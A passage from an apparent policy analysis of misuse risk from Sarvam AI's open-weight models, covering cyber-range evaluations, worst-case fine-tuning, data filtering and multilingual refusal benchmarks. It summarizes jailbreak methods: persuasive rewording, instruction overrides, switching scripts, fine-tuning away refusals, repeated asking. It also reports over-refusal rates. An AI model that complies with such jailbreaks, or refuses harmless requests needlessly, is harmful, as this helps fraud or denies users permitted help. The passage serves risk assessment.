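Reflection AI concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help. The scores are compatible with that, but the trial was not designed to show it, because it had no group without a language model. It measured Beam's marginal risk relative to Kimi K3. Ten people per group is also too few to detect a rare but serious effect. One of the ten people with Kimi K3 produced a much better plan than anyone else, and the trial can't show whether that was due to luck, the model or the person.

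Beam and Kimi K3 are both probably stronger than Sarvam-105B. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the first stage of Beam's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four to five times as much as Sarvam-105B's. If most novices could not get a usable plan out of Beam or Kimi K3 in an afternoon, they probably could not get one out of Sarvam-105B either.

### Cyber tests of open models

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because testers can put a model in a sealed-off network and see how far it gets. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, put two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

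AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill. AISI classed 18 as suitable for a technical person without a security background, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for someone with three to ten years' experience and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind at all four difficulty levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind overall.

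The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI calls a cyber range. The main range has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which left it nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time.

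A slightly lower success rate at each step can reduce a model's chance of finishing a long attack much more than its chance of finishing a short task. Suppose a model gets one try at each of 32 steps. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will finish about 19% of its attacks. At 90% it will finish about 3%, and at 80% fewer than one in a thousand. Real models can retry a step, so these numbers are only illustrative.

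AISI noted several limits. The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's. But the testers did not tune their setup to get the best out of the open models, so they probably slightly underestimated them. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It warned that open models might not match the most recent jump at the frontier on the same schedule.

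That jump was large. In AISI's tests in April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Open models improved too. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models.

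### Where Sarvam-105B probably stands

Judging by its software scores, Sarvam-105B was at least 16 months behind the closed frontier when it came out. If its cyber ability lags by the same amount, it would be roughly 9 to 12 months or more behind the best open models. That is a large assumption, but the model's 1.5% success rate on hard command-line tasks also suggests weak cyber ability, because an automated attack consists largely of command-line work.

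According to AISI, the best models in 2023 could complete some tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. A model comparable with the frontier of late 2024 would fall somewhere in between. The March version of Sarvam-105B could therefore probably do some of the easier tasks in isolation, but it would be very unlikely to get far through the 32-step attack.

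Beam's results support this estimate. Reflection AI gave it 50 security challenges, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a protected system, and allowed up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. Sarvam-105B would probably solve fewer of the easy challenges, because Beam is newer, has more than twice as many active parameters, and its developer trained it specifically for coding and multi-step work.

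As in biology, a model can know about security without being able to carry out an attack. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon's tests of the model found better theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity but no change in risk on practical challenges. Sarvam-105B could plausibly do well on a written security exam and still fail at practical hacking tasks.

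These estimates apply only to the March weights. The November version may be more capable of an attack if it is better at using tools, and EKA-1 would need a separate estimate.

### Do criminals gain from cheap, mid-level models?

A model can be useful to a criminal even if it can't complete a difficult attack. Many organisations have poor security, and someone who can cheaply try thousands of them needs only a few successes.

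AISI's cost figures suggest that cheap models have an advantage on easy work. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, making DeepSeek about 45 times cheaper. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore complete 80 such tasks with Claude or about 3,570 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the open model, was months behind, but that did not matter on tasks within its ability.

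Given these figures, Sarvam-105B's low price does not add to the case for worrying about it in particular. A full 100-million-token run of the simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at the advertised price. Even if Sarvam gave its model away, an attacker would save little more than a dollar per run and would have a weaker model. Price could make Sarvam-105B attractive compared with the leading closed models, but not the cheapest Chinese ones.

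In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The frontier models of that period, which would be mid-level now, were therefore already good enough to help one person commit serious crimes on a considerable scale. Sarvam-105B is still weaker, scoring more than 20 points below Claude Sonnet 4 at repairing software. A successor that closed this gap would be about as capable as the models that criminal found useful, even if it was still far behind the frontier.

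Attackers sometimes use weaker models than they have to. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to write its commands. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group, which could presumably have obtained a stronger model but may have cared more about convenience. The commands were fairly simple, and the hackers could probably have written them by hand, so the case is better evidence that attackers use such models than that they gain much from them.

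Mid-level models could currently help criminals most with writing fraudulent messages. A convincing message to a bank's customers requires fluent writing rather than skill with software, and Sarvam's models write Indian languages well. Tests of hacking ability would miss this kind of help, so a low score on them doesn't show that criminals have no use for the model.

### In which field does a lagging model matter sooner?

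A lagging model will probably give significant help with cyberattacks sooner than with biological attacks. A cyberattack consists of text and commands, which a language model can produce itself. A failed attempt is usually apparent within seconds, and the model can try again for very little money. In biology, a person has to do the physical work, may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and must pay for materials each time.

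Partial ability is also more useful to a cyberattacker than to someone trying to build a biological weapon. An attacker can do a lot of damage with a model that can break into only the worst-protected 1% of companies. Someone whom a model has guided through half of a biological weapons project still has no weapon, though they may be closer to one.

By contrast, Sarvam-105B probably answers biology questions at about expert level or better, but it seems weak at the software work that attacks require. The software ability would matter first, since biology knowledge is hard for a novice to turn into harm. An Indian developer is also most likely to make rapid progress in software, because customers will pay for it and the model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

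Biology could still become the more serious concern in the long run, partly because its worst outcome is far worse. Another reason is that cyber defenders can use frontier models to find and repair flaws, so an attack that a given model can carry out today may fail in a year, at least against organisations that install their updates. Better models do not make the laboratory work needed to produce a particular pathogen any harder, so a developer that always stays two years behind the frontier will still reach whatever level of biological help is dangerous, two years after the leaders do.

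## Does releasing the weights change the answer?

Open release strengthens the case for testing, because a developer can do very little about a problem it discovers after publishing the weights. Publishing Sarvam-105B adds little risk if an attacker could use a better open model for every harmful purpose, but the developer has to check this before release, because the answer is of little use afterward.

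### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August, because deleting the model's page would not delete other people's copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at over three million a month.

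The developer can also no longer see how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and close suspicious accounts. A developer that releases the weights can publish filters with them, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

Refusals do not survive well either. Casper and colleagues report that, in tests by outside teams, several hundred steps of further training have undone the best methods for making safeguards permanent. Thousands of text models altered with the aim of disabling their safeguards are already public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that one capable team can publish an altered copy for everyone else, so most users would need no skill to benefit. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for something harmless, according to *Beyond the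 Binary* (2026). A bank that trained Sarvam-30B on its customer-service records might lose some of the refusals without noticing.

Finally, a test of the model exactly as released may underestimate what people will be able to do with it later, because better tools, longer reasoning and further training can all improve its abilities. Sarvam's own November update seems to have improved them, and another well-funded team could in principle have done something similar with the March weights. Stronger open models would also gain from new tools, so Sarvam-105B would not necessarily catch up with them.

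The test therefore has to come before the release and has to measure capability. A refusal score is still useful because most people will use the official copy unaltered, but it is very weak evidence of how an altered copy would behave.

Sarvam AI published both of its March models on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and on AIKosh, the Indian government's equivalent. The Apache licence allows others to post modified copies, and at least one other team has already posted a compressed version of Sarvam-30B, made for a competition to reduce the energy that models use. Its *Model Card* says that it is only for the competition and should behave like the original. The card mentions no safety test of the compressed version, although Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

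Testing the March weights now would therefore be too late to influence their release. It could still help a ministry decide whether to install the model, and it would give Sarvam a baseline for its next release.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most thorough public example of testing before an open release is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that Sarvam chose as a peer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning before publishing the model. In this method, experts further train an open model to be as harmful as they can make it, then test it.

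OpenAI assumed the attacker would be a skilled team with specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, so it probably trained the model more effectively than most real attackers would.

The researchers first produced a version of the model that almost never refused requests, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, using specialist questions, exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and a web browser. They trained another for cyberattacks, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, which it worked on from a command line. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

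Wallace and colleagues compared specially trained versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, they also used three open models for comparison: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results they reported for the gpt-oss versions.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
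| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser |
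| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The training substantially improved the model's biology results, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. Refusals can make a low score misleading. On the test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training material specifically for that.

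Retraining made hardly any difference to cyber ability. The retrained model did slightly better on the hardest puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Repeated attempts improved the results only slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

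According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to the High level in biology or cyber, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not brought the model to High in either area. On the second question, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues thought the marginal risk was small, though they accepted that the model might add a little biological capability.

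OpenAI was judging its own product, which is a reason for some caution. But the comparison with other open models, if anything, made gpt-oss look more dangerous, because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss and left its rivals as they were. The estimate of gpt-oss's absolute danger is less reliable, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might have got further by training the model on large amounts of additional biology text. Wallace and colleagues also warn developers to consider absolute risk, because small advances can add up.

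The results are mostly reassuring for Sarvam-105B. gpt-oss did much better than Sarvam-105B in independent tests, yet it added little to what the open models available in August 2025 could already do. Sarvam-105B came out seven months later, when the best open models were stronger, so even a retrained version of it would probably add less.

That is an inference from one model to another, and Sarvam-105B could gain more from retraining than gpt-oss did. OpenAI did not expect gpt-oss's general abilities to change much, because the model had already had extensive training in reasoning and tool use. A less polished model may have more room to improve, and the November update suggests that Sarvam's did. Browsing also helped gpt-oss in biology, and web search is Sarvam-105B's strongest skill. Poor tool use held gpt-oss back in cyber, and Sarvam says it has reduced that weakness in its own model.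 A worst-case test of the November weights could therefore give a rather different result from one of the March weights.

### Has anyone else done this?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* has since appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but few developers seem to have followed its example. In a 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. There is also no standard procedure for these tests. Results can depend heavily on the training material and settings, and one failed attempt to make a model dangerous doesn't show that other attempts would fail.

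Researchers have also applied the idea to biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how to measure the computing needed to restore knowledge that a developer left out. This would matter for India if the IndiaAI Mission funded such a model, but it is less relevant to Sarvam-105B.

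The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, is more directly useful. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, wrote it with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. The framework treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release, but it is written for models near the frontier. For releases well below the frontier, it recommends only "simplified evaluation" and self-governance by the community and industry.

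On that advice, Sarvam-105B would not need anything like the gpt-oss study, but it would still need some evaluation, and someone would have to establish that its biology and cyber abilities were well below the frontier. Z.AI has a commercial interest in light rules for open models, but it seems to have been fairly careful with its own strongest one. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

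Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer 30B, a small open model released in August 2026, covers chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. The model has the same size and licence as Sarvam-30B, so neither size nor licence is a good reason for a developer to say nothing about these risks.

### Could Sarvam leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Further training can remove a model's refusals fairly easily because the model still contains the hazardous knowledge. A developer could instead leave hazardous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it.

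O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, a little over 8% of the total. In the second, a small language model classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. The stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

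The filtered models knew much less about the subject. They did no better than chance on one form of the test and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. More importantly for an open model, they still did worse than an unfiltered model after another 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Safeguards added after training had failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

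This is promising, but 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder than paying for the computing. Their models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

Filtering also did not stop the models from answering well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. An additional safeguard prevented this, but none of the defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied documents. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that much of a model's help to novices lies in finding and explaining the right paper. If so, a filtered model with good web search could still provide some of that help.

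OpenAI got less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. The difference may be because halving a dataset is much milder than removing nearly every relevant document. OpenAI had to test the finished model to learn how capable it was in biology, so filtering is not a substitute for a capability test.

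Later work suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models were as poor at medicine as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It is uncertain whether the trend continues to the size of Sarvam-105B, because those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

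Sarvam is well placed to use filtering because it trains from scratch and prepares its own data. The filtering would also take little computing time. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. Scaled up to the 12 trillion tokens used for Sarvam-105B, the same work would take roughly 15 hours on Sarvam's subsidised allocation of 4,096 H100s.

The human work would be harder. Sarvam would need biologists to decide what to remove. It would also need word lists and labelled examples in the ten Indian languages that make up a substantial part of its training text. An English filter would presumably catch most of the technical literature on pathogens but would miss translations. Sarvam would have to filter the training text it generates with other models as well.

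Cyber knowledge is much harder to filter, because the same material teaches people to attack and defend computers. Casper and colleagues regard this as an open problem. A strict filter would remove knowledge that a model meant partly for security work, such as EKA-1, needs.

Even in biology, a filter that removes too much could make a model less useful to a hospital or vaccine maker. Some researchers are trying to put the hazardous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during training and works better than ordinary filtering when some documents are mislabeled. A developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the full one for trusted users.

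*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained, by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer then deletes. Sarvam's two models have this design, so the company might be able to use the method without training new models from scratch. The method is still experimental. When the researchers left out either of their two additions to an earlier technique, the model still answered 66% to 70% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly after the experts were deleted. No method of this kind can help with the weights Sarvam has already published.

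### The case for publishing anyway

One good reason for India to want open models is that outsiders can test them. Any laboratory with enough computing power can examine Sarvam-105B, or try worst-case fine-tuning on it, without asking the company. A closed model's developer decides who gets that access. Openness therefore makes up for some of what Sarvam has not published about safety, although outsiders can start testing only once the weights are public.

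Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs that the developer has no commercial reason to meet. A university could train Sarvam-30B further on Santali, or a clinic with a poor internet connection could run it locally. CERT-In could run an open model on its own servers, and no foreign government could cut off its access, as happened with Claude Mythos. Released weights can't be recalled, which makes a mistake hard to correct but is also much of why they are valuable to a country worried about its supply of models.

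Developers can test a model before releasing it and still provide nearly all of these benefits. If Sarvam had spent a few extra weeks testing its March models, the university, the clinic and CERT-In would have had them a few weeks later. A developer with doubts can also give selected researchers access first, as Z.AI did.

Defenders of immediate release can reply that stronger open models are already public, so one more weak model changes nothing. Their argument is helped by the fact that nobody can recall an open model. An attacker will still have GLM 5.3 next year, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model or restrict it to selected customers. The best baseline for an open release is therefore other open models, and comparing it with a closed one can make it look safer than it is.

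The reply holds if the stronger model is better at the harmful task itself, if it stays ahead after attackers retrain both models, and if the same person could realistically obtain and run it. GLM 5.3 probably meets all three conditions when compared with the March Sarvam-105B, at least for someone working in English with access to large computers or a hosting service.

The same is probably true of Sarvam-30B. Someone who wants a model that fits on a laptop can choose Muse Glimmer, which is the same size as Sarvam-30B. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it a score of 35, compared with 36 for Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model. Kimi K2.5 was well ahead of gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index.

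The reply is much less secure for EKA-1 and the November version of Sarvam-105B, because nobody has published the measurements needed to compare them with other models. It is also weaker where the user's language matters or where the Indian model is the only one on a closed network. A developer that gets the comparison wrong can correct the mistake once somebody notices if it hosts the model, but not if it has released the weights. A developer releasing weights should therefore want a wider margin before concluding that a rival's model makes its own harmless.

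## Do weaker safeguards in Indian languages add a danger of their own?

Weaker safeguards in Indian languages probably add little to the risk of a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, because a model that fails to refuse still can't give help beyond its capabilities. They matter more for fraud and incitement, which take fluent writing but not much technical skill.

The argument for a separate danger is that someone who reads only Marathi might get harmful help from Sarvam-105B that they could not get from GLM 5.3, even though GLM 5.3 is the stronger model. Most developers concentrate their safety training on English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Marathi. A foreign model's answer may be too garbled to use, but an Indian model's is less likely to be, since its developer built it to write Indian languages well.

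If this is right, it is a real exception to the marginal-risk argument, which assumes that an attacker can switch to something better.

### What researchers have tested

Three sets of tests from 2026 measure how models respond to harmful requests in Indian languages. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tried to get 12 models to break their rules in 12 South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) put persuasively worded harmful requests to five open models. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy, a filter that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe.

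| Project | Languages | Models tested | Indian model | Biological requests | Cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, *IndicJR* | 12 | 12 | Sarvam 1 Base | Yes | Yes, on illicit access |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, *IndicSafe* | 12 | 10 | None | No category | No category |
| Mondal and colleagues | 4, plus English | 5, and 2 more in one category | Sarvam-M | No category | Yes, on malware |
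| Bramhecha and colleagues | 10, plus English | Filters only | None | No separate score | No separate score |

None of the projects tested Sarvam-105B, Param2 or EKA-1. Sarvam-M is adapted from a French model, so its refusals may partly come from the French developer's training. Sarvam 1 Base is a small, early model and, as its name suggests, has probably had little training in following or refusing instructions. Sarvam AI's later safety training could have made Sarvam-105B better at refusing harmful requests than either model, but the company has published no refusal rates for any language.

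### How much weaker are the safeguards?

The most useful figures come from Mondal and colleagues, who started with 300 harmful questions in ten categories, including malware, physical harm, fraud and hate speech. They reworded each question in six persuasive ways and translated these versions into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, which gave 7,200 requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every answer from one (a clear refusal) to five (full compliance). A score of four or five meant the answer contained clearly prohibited content.

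The table shows the percentage of answers with such a score.

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Punjabi | Malware requests, all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 68.7 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.3 | 81.7 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3-Nanda 10B | 68.3 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 23.2 | 40.8 |

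These rates are high, but they may be overstated by a few points. In a sample of 400 answers, people judged 67% to be harmful, while Gemini judged 73% harmful.

Sarvam-M did about as badly as three of the four foreign models. Larger foreign models were tested only on requests involving physical harm, and they did better there. GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers 46% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 47%, compared with 81% for Sarvam-M.

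For persuasive requests, English was not much safer than the Indian languages. The five models in the table gave harmful answers to an average of 66% of these requests in English, about the same as in Marathi and Bengali, compared with 72% in Hindi and 59% in Punjabi. The language gap was much larger for plain requests, which made no attempt at persuasion. Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 27% of plain requests in English but more than 60% in Marathi and Punjabi. Gemma and Qwen showed a similar pattern. The plain-request comparison did not include Sarvam-M.

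Switching to an Indian language may help a casual user who asks only once. It helps a determined user much less, because they can often get past the English safeguards too.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's *IndicJR* is the only one of these projects with a category for biological requests, but its best-known numbers come from its main test, which used harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text. The researchers added instructions meant to override the model's rules and counted an attack as successful if the model complied. The success rate fell from 75.5% when the text was in its native script to 41.6% when it was in Latin letters, as many Indians type on their phones. This drop doesn't show that models are safer in romanised Hindi, because the tasks were harmless and the models had to answer in a special format.

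A smaller part of the same project gave the models plain harmful requests about chemical, biological and illicit-access topics and let them answer freely. The share of requests they failed to refuse ranged from 12% for GPT-4o to 21% for Llama 3.3 70B, and was 18% for Sarvam 1 Base. There were only 60 requests, five in each of 12 languages, so Sarvam's 18% represents about 11 answers, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%. English was not one of the languages, so these figures cannot show whether the models refused less often than they would in English.

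The other results for Sarvam 1 Base are hard to interpret. In the special format, 39% of its answers to harmful requests triggered a detector for unsafe terms, compared with about 2% or less for ten of the other models. But a weak model that just repeated the question might trigger the detector too. Sarvam 1 Base followed the format in only 19% of its answers in the main test. The paper also reports a 96% attack success rate and an 85% abstention rate for the model, which are inconsistent if abstentions don't count as successes.

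### Inconsistent answers and needless refusals

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's *IndicSafe* has 500 prompts, which native speakers translated into each of the 12 languages. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. A model's answers to all 12 translations of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because a different result in just one of the 12 languages counts as disagreement. If each language independently got the usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. The inconsistency is still a problem for a company that tests its chatbot in English and assumes the result holds in Telugu.

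The rate of unsafe answers varied more by model than by language. It was 1% for Grok-3 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, but 45.5% for an old Mistral model and 49.5% for an old Qwen model. Weak safeguards in Indian languages are therefore avoidable, though these prompts were milder than persuasive requests for malware.

The share of safe answers was lower in Odia than in Hindi, mainly because more Odia answers were ambiguous or refusals. More than half of the Qwen model's Odia answers were ambiguous. This is bad for Odia speakers, but it is not evidence that they can get more help with dangerous tasks.

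Needless refusals are also a safeguard failure. The Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, the highest rate for any model and language. A developer that tried to fix weak refusals by making its model more cautious could end up with a model that also refuses many harmless questions, such as a farmer's question about pesticides.

Developers can add a filter without retraining the model itself. Bramhecha and colleagues built one by adapting Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using about 25,000 training examples in each language. They measured its F1 score, which combines how much unsafe text a filter catches with how often the text it flags is unsafe; a perfect filter scores 1. The filter scored 0.89 on English requests and averaged 0.88 across the ten Indian languages, so the gap between English and Indian languages almost disappeared.

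The reported results on XSTest, an English test of whether models refuse harmless prompts, are less convincing. Bramhecha and colleagues report that the filter blocked no harmless prompts and missed about 41% of the unsafe ones. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones, but the published percentages fit exactly if the researchers counted 449 prompts as unsafe and only one as harmless. In that case, the filter blocked 263 prompts, at least 63 of which must have been harmless.

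After checking the filter's error rates, Sarvam could still put a filter like this in front of its own assistant, but not in front of downloaded copies.

### Capability, fluency and refusal

A model gives someone serious help only if it is capable of doing so, can explain the answer in a language the person understands, and does not refuse. Multiplying the probabilities of these three conditions gives a rough idea of which one matters most.

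Suppose a novice asks in Marathi for help with a difficult laboratory step. A model is "capable" here if its advice would get the novice past that step when they would otherwise fail, which is much harder than answering a biology exam question. The last row is about a fraudulent message to a bank's customers.

| Model and task | Capable | Clear in Marathi | Fails to refuse | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
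| Indian model, biology | 2% | 90% | 70% | 1.3% |
| Indian model with better refusals, biology | 2% | 90% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Stronger foreign open model, biology | 10% | 60% | 40% | 2.4% |
| The same foreign model with its refusals removed, biology | 10% | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| Indian model, fraudulent message | 95% | 90% | 57% | 49% |

The 70% and 57% are close to Sarvam-M's rates for persuasive requests in Marathi, overall and for fraud. The other numbers are invented.

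Capability is the limiting factor in biology. Even if the Indian model wrote perfect Marathi and never refused, the total could not rise above 2%. The foreign model is more useful to the novice despite its worse Marathi and better refusals. For the fraudulent message, almost any modern model is capable enough, so refusals make a large difference.

Refusals matter even less when someone can keep asking. If a model fails to refuse 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Asking again is much less useful when the model does not know the answer.

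The language argument would become serious if the Indian model were more capable. In the example, raising its capability from 2% to about 4% would make it more useful to the novice than the foreign model as released. At 10%, the same capability as the foreign model, its overall figure would be 6.3%, slightly higher than that of even the foreign version with no refusals. An Indian model that writes Marathi much better than its rivals doesn't have to match them in biology to be the most useful one to this novice, but it has to come fairly close.

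None of these projects measured the first column. Mondal and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains prohibited content, even if that content is wrong or useless. Gemma 3 4B gave such answers to 76% of malware requests, almost as often as Sarvam-M, although it is a very small model and would probably be little help in a real attack. *IndicJR* and *IndicSafe* also limited answers to 256 and 200 tokens, which leaves little room for detailed technical help.

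The evidence on fluency is better but mixed. Llama-3-Nanda, which is adapted for Hindi, gave harmful answers 68% of the time in Hindi and 23% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues suggest that models are easier to persuade in languages they know well, and that some answers in other languages seem safe only because they are badly written. In a small test with Punjabi requests about illegal activity, 82% of the answers were harmful when the model replied in English, compared with 69% otherwise. But poor writing cannot fully explain Nanda's results, because its clear refusals also rose from 15% in Hindi to 55% in Punjabi.

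These results support the idea that a fluent model with weak refusals is more dangerous than a clumsy one, but they do not show that only Indian models are fluent enough to be dangerous. Gemma 3 4B gave harmful answers in Bengali more often than Sarvam-M did, and Gemini would presumably not have scored Gemma's answers so highly if they were gibberish. Sarvam AI itself trusted Google's Gemini 3 to judge writing in 22 Indian languages. Indian models may have a larger advantage in smaller languages such as Santali, which none of these projects tested.

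### Who would gain?

Weaker safeguards in Indian languages would most help people who read no English and cannot easily translate it. This group could be very large, since only about one person in ten reported speaking English in India's 2011 census. But few of them are likely to be able to attempt a biological attack, because advanced science teaching in India is mostly in English, as are most research papers and equipment manuals.

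A fluent Indian model could lower that barrier a little. Sarvam-105B might be good at explaining an English paper in Marathi, but the person would still have to do the laboratory work.

Free translation tools already do much of the same job. Mondal and colleagues used Google Translate to translate their requests from English into Indian languages, the direction someone would need to read an English answer. Native speakers checked 50 translations in each language and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning. Long technical explanations are probably harder to translate than short requests, but a determined person could check a doubtful passage with a second tool.

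Anyone who can use a translator can also use a stronger foreign model, including altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. For that person, Sarvam-105B's weak Marathi safeguards add almost no danger, except perhaps on a closed network with no translator and no other model.

Language matters even less for automated cyberattacks. A model that can use a computer works in commands and code, which are the same whatever language its user speaks. The user only has to state a goal and understand the result. A foreign model's mediocre Marathi could be good enough for that, so better Marathi would not make up for Sarvam-105B's weakness at command-line work.

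### Which test does the evidence support?

The evidence is a good reason to test Sarvam-105B's refusals in every language Sarvam advertises. The test would need the same requests in English to show whether refusals are weaker in Indian languages or weak in general. It should include requests in both native script and Latin letters, and enough harmless requests to detect whether the model refuses everything it handles poorly.

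This evidence alone is not a reason to run a biological-weapons evaluation, because none of it measures capability. But if Sarvam-105B turned out to be dangerously capable in English, the language results would matter much more, because Sarvam could not assume that refusals that worked in English would also work for people using its assistant in Hindi. It would need to test refusals in Hindi separately.

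### Fraud and incitement

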